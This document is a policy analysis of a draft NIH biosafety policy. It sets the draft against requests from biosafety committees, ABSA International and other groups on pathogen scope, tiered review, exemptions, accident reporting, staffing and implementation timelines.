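| Cover unmodified pathogens | Yes, from RG2 up |
| Give low-risk work lighter review | Partly: one IBC member can approve it, but the long list of exemptions goes |
| Let institutions lower containment | Partly: NIH keeps the first decision on RG3 and RG4 agents |
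| Raise the standing of IBCs | Partly: NIH must approve each institution's Assurance but sets no minimum staffing |
| Fund IBCs | No |
| Leave plant research to others | Yes, though some people wanted IBCs to keep it |
| Allow time to prepare | Partly: six months, with guidance to come |
| Cover research regardless of funding | Partly: only at institutions with NIH funding |
| Write the rules into law | No: only Congress could do this |

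### Unmodified pathogens and Risk Groups

The most widely supported request was to cover unmodified pathogens. IBC members at Iowa State University and the University of Chicago told NIH that this was appropriate given the risks. The Chicago members also suggested covering organisms that scientists alter with chemicals or radiation, which the draft does. In its February slides, NIH justified the wider scope by saying that the danger does not depend only on the technique.

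People disagreed more about which risk groups the rules should cover. Participants in Boston told NIH that RG2 pathogens vary widely and that reviewing all of them could burden committees. One respondent to ABSA International's survey wanted federal rules on unmodified pathogens to start at RG3, with institutions reviewing RG2 work themselves. Another said that the escape of an RG2 pathogen could still seriously harm public health. NIH included RG2 but lets one committee member approve the work, which addresses much of the concern about burden.

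For some universities, the draft would require more reorganization than additional review. Iowa State already reviews unmodified organisms, but through a committee separate from its IBC. Under the draft, that committee's approval would count only if the committee met the membership rules for an IBC, so the university might have to merge the two or move the reviews to the IBC.

NIH also kept Risk Groups, as ABSA International had asked. A participant at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, told NIH that Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels are often synonymous and that using a single term would avoid confusion. The draft distinguishes between the two, and NIH needs to correct this misunderstanding. In Boston, investigators disagreed about whether an agent's Risk Group should depend on how easily it spreads. NIH sided with those who thought it should. ASM members had asked for flexibility in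 classifying modified pathogens. The draft provides this indirectly by having committees look up the Risk Group of the parent pathogen and then assess the modification.

### Three tiers for low-risk and high-risk work

ABSA International proposed sorting research into three tiers:

1. **Low risk.** The scientist registers the work, or one reviewer approves it. Examples are adding harmless marker genes to microbes and working with well-characterized human cells.
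2. **Moderate risk.** One or more designated members review the work. Examples are well-understood changes to RG2 agents and infecting animals at ABSL-2, the animal version of BSL-2.
3. **Higher risk.** The full committee reviews all RG3, RG4 and select agent work, along with gene drives, multidrug-resistant organisms, and RG2 agents or procedures that the committee rarely sees.

The draft also has a lighter route and a full-committee route, but it often sends the same experiment down a different one.

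| Research | ABSA International | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Marker gene in a harmless bacterium | Registration or one reviewer | One member or a subgroup |
| Routine genetic change to a familiar RG2 pathogen | Designated members | Full IBC |
| Select agent toxin, in amounts small enough to be exempt from the select agent rules | Designated members | Full IBC |
| Unmodified RG2 pathogen that is new to the committee | Full IBC | One member or a subgroup |
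| Unmodified, multidrug-resistant RG2 bacterium | Full IBC | One member or a subgroup |
| Unmodified anthrax bacterium | Full IBC | One member or a subgroup |

Technique still matters under the draft. NIH generally requires review by the full committee for a modified RG2 pathogen and by one member for an unmodified one. A modification can make a pathogen more dangerous, so full review is a reasonable precaution for some experiments. But making a routine change to a bacterium the committee knows well may be safer than working with an unmodified, drug-resistant strain it has never reviewed. ABSA International's tiers handle both cases better.

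Under its approach, each IBC would write its own criteria for the middle tier. Two universities could then review the same experiment differently, and NIH would find it hard to tell whether a committee was using its experience or cutting corners. NIH could keep its fixed list and adopt only the proposal's requirement for full review of any RG2 pathogen that a committee has not reviewed before.

Delegated review was one of the most common requests, raised at Iowa State, in Baltimore, in Boston and in a December 2025 webinar where biosafety administrators spoke with NIH. One survey respondent passed on an IBC chair's estimate that a single reviewer or the safety officer could handle 75% of the institution's work. Another respondent warned that most laboratory-acquired infections happen at the middle tier and wanted reviewers there to know the agent and the procedures well. That fits published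 infection counts, in which RG2 pathogens predominate. The draft lets any IBC member act as the delegate and does not require the member to know the agent.

Many people had also suggested letting a safety officer approve low-risk work. The draft would allow this only if the officer is a member of the IBC. Institutions can easily arrange that, and those with high-containment laboratories would have to put the officer on the committee anyway.

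NIH was less accommodating on exemptions. IBC members at Johns Hopkins University suggested that NIH could exempt fruit fly experiments because they carry little risk. Several survey respondents complained that the current Guidelines exempt much of the work with genetically modified mice and rats but not similar work with zebrafish. One pointed out that rodents can escape, whereas zebrafish cannot survive outside a heated facility. The draft removes this inconsistency by requiring approval for work with the rodents as well as the fish.

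Not everyone in the profession wanted more exemptions. One respondent argued that NIH should require scientists to register every experiment with recombinant DNA, so that investigators could trace accidents and look for patterns. The respondent also wanted NIH to collect anonymous safety data from across the country before it reduced any oversight. The draft would create a national data center, but NIH would relax some rules before the center had any data. Public health laboratory staff urged NIH to base the level of oversight on the accident reports it already receives.

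Registration without a wait for approval, which ABSA International would accept for the lowest tier, could satisfy most people on both sides.

### What NIH would leave to institutions

Biosafety administrators, microbiologists and the Chicago committee all wanted institutions to make more decisions about containment without asking NIH. In February, NIH had presented two options for RG3 and RG4 agents. It could review every request to lower containment, or review only the first and let IBCs approve later ones. For work moving from BSL-2 to BSL-1, the options were to have NIH decide or to let the IBC decide. In both cases the draft adopts the option that gives IBCs more power.

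NIH had good reason not to go further. The Chicago members acknowledged that institutions differ in their resources and expertise, and a committee's expertise should be established before it reviews its first weakened RG3 virus. Biosafety Now pushed in the opposite direction, telling NIH that the agency could play a greater role in approving individual projects. The draft gives NIH that role for some new and animal-borne agents but generally moves decisions toward institutions.

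For clinical trials, the Chicago members asked for tiers so that low-risk gene transfer trials could skip IBC review. NIH did roughly that by listing the kinds of product that need review. Respondents to ABSA International's survey disagreed about whether IBCs should review these trials at all. Some wanted IBCs to stop because the Food and Drug Administration and ethics boards already review them. Others said that those bodies protect participants, while an IBC also considers the nurses who give the product and the pharmacists who prepare it.

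Several respondents singled out CAR-T therapy, in which doctors treat a patient with engineered immune cells, and asked why committees must keep discussing a treatment that has become common. ABSA International put standard CAR-T protocols in its middle tier. The draft may still require full committee review of these protocols, because it requires that review for products "capable of shedding, replicating, or integrating", and CAR-T cells multiply in the patient. NIH should say whether "replicating" includes ordinary cell division.

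ABSA International wanted NIH to ask for accident reports only when the risk was significant, and the committees in Chicago and Baltimore also asked for a risk-based threshold or more local handling. Staff from universities with large research programs told NIH that IBCs could decide which incidents were important enough to report. Under the draft, NIH still makes that decision but leaves many minor BSL-2 incidents to the IBC. Biosafety Now, by contrast, asked for full transparency about accidents, and the draft largely meets that request by requiring institutions to post their reports.

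Some campus safety staff and Boston investigators suggested letting workers report anonymously, which they thought would encourage people to come forward without fear of punishment. Neither approach allows this. The draft offers a confidential channel for near misses, but only to institutions. NIH could let individuals use it too.

### Standing, staff and money

ABSA International asked NIH to give IBCs authority and funding comparable to those of committees that oversee human and animal research. NIH shares the aim of giving IBCs comparable authority, and the Biosafety Assurance would give university leaders formal responsibility for the whole program. But a committee can have formal authority and still lack the time to use it. Participants in the Boston groups wanted NIH to ensure that IBCs' capabilities grew along with their responsibilities, but the draft has no provision to ensure this.

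A group of campus safety staff suggested giving biosafety programs a percentage of grant money. The draft has no such provision, and its absence would be hardest on small institutions. Staff from colleges with small research programs said that staffing an IBC at all is often a challenge. Participants at Johns Hopkins, which already reviews unmodified pathogens, warned that a wider scope could affect places with fewer resources.

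Some of the most popular comments in ABSA International's survey, including two with nine likes each, called for biosafety to be part of the grant process. One respondent wanted NIH to consider an institution's safety record when making awards, so that laboratories with poor practices would be less competitive. Another wanted checks before the money arrived, so that safety officers would not have to chase scientists afterward. Campus safety staff suggested adding a section to the grant application to certify that the institution has a capable program.

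The Assurance would do some of this, because NIH would have to approve it before covered research could proceed. However, it describes the institution, not the project, so grant reviewers would not learn from it how a particular laboratory planned to handle a virus. Asking every applicant for a full biosafety plan would waste effort, since most applications don't win funding. NIH could instead ask for a plan only from applicants who are likely to receive an award and want to work at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

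The profession also disagreed about what qualifications a Biological Safety Officer should need. ABSA International strongly opposed any requirement for advanced degrees or professional credentials. It argued that many people cannot qualify for a credential until mid-career, that some cannot afford one, and that a simple program may not need one. One survey respondent wanted dedicated, credentialed officers so that managers could not add the job to an unqualified person's workload. Another stressed practical experience over classroom training, especially for RG3 work.

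The draft sets no qualifications for biosafety officers, as ABSA International wanted. ABSA's argument is convincing for a college with a few BSL-1 laboratories but much less so for an institution that handles tuberculosis. NIH could require hands-on experience for officers who oversee BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories without requiring anyone to have a degree.

NIH may also have met a smaller request about the outside members who represent the community on an IBC. ABSA International complained that NIH's current limits on how far away these members may live, and its view of what counts as a conflict of interest, leave too few eligible volunteers. The draft contains no distance limit, though NIH could restore one in its guidance.

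### Time to prepare

Iowa State's committee asked for an "appropriate implementation period", and ABSA International asked for a realistic one that took account of available resources. Neither said how long it should be. ABSA also wanted NIH to provide guidance and training before the policy took effect. NIH has promised guidance and, as of February, planned to release it with the final policy, which would leave institutions up to six months to use it.

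Six months could be enough for a large university with an experienced IBC. A college that has never had one would have to recruit at least five members, train them, write procedures, get its Assurance approved and review all its existing work with biohazards, in roughly that order. Even an experienced committee would face a surge of applications for research that is currently exempt. NIH could keep the six-month deadline for RG3 and RG4 work and allow another year for existing projects at BSL-1, where a delay would do little harm.

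Staff from small programs also said ready-made forms, procedures and templates would reduce the burden on IBCs. The draft supplies templates for minutes and accident reports, which would mainly make records more consistent. A model application form and a worked risk assessment would save a new committee more time.

### Plants, animals and other agencies

Iowa State's committee, which oversees research on large farm animals, warned that plant pathogens could damage the economy and the environment even without making people ill. It also warned that IBCs might have to reduce those risks. Survey respondents were divided. One wrote, "If the NIH wouldn't fund it, they shouldn't regulate it." Others wanted a "One Health" approach, which treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as connected.

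NIH largely took the narrower view. Its February slides had pointed out that other agencies have authority over some of what the Guidelines now cover, but that argument holds only where those agencies' rules cover the work. One respondent noted that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) does not cover the transport of livestock pathogens within a state, and wanted someone to oversee laboratory work with these pathogens even if NIH did not.

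Biosafety staff also complained that they often do not know what other agencies have approved on their campuses. Some said they had no part in permits and inspections by USDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They asked that, if NIH lets research proceed under another agency's oversight, it at least require the scientist to give the IBC a copy of the permit.

ABSA International, ASM members, biosafety administrators and public health laboratory staff all said federal agencies need to coordinate their rules. A survey respondent asked why laboratories could not have something like the single medical form that clears a child for band, theater, soccer and track. The draft helps by following the BMBL on risk assessment, but NIH alone cannot merge other agencies' requirements. Institutions would also have to deal with the separate review committees that the July 2026 policy requires.

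### Laboratories without NIH money

ABSA International and Biosafety Now wanted the policy to apply universally, but the draft does not, because NIH can set conditions only for those it funds.

Some biosafety professionals concluded that NIH is the wrong agency to oversee biosafety. One comment with nine likes called for moving oversight to agencies with regulatory authority, arguing that the current rules leave large areas of research without proper supervision. Another respondent wanted the standards in federal regulations so that they would not change with each administration. One person feared that officials would use biosafety policies to discredit science, and preferred to rely more on professional organizations and on local and international guidelines.

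For public health laboratories, the more immediate question is what counts as research. They test samples to detect and track disease, and their staff raised the issue with NIH in February because of the planned expansion to unmodified pathogens. The draft defines biomedical research by its topic but does not define research itself. For example, a state laboratory with an NIH grant might sequence influenza samples to follow an outbreak and later use them in a scientific paper. The policy probably covers the second use but not the first, and the laboratory would need to know before it started because the draft requires approval in advance.

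The policy could also affect laboratories that do no NIH-funded research. Peter Iwen, director of the Nebraska Public Health Laboratory, told APHL's magazine that most public health laboratories do no such research but handle dangerous pathogens under the Federal Select Agent Program, which uses the NIH Guidelines as one source of regulatory guidance. When NIH replaces the Guidelines, the program will have to decide whether to adopt the new policy in their place. NIH should settle this with the program before the Guidelines expire, so that these laboratories do not have to follow expired guidance.
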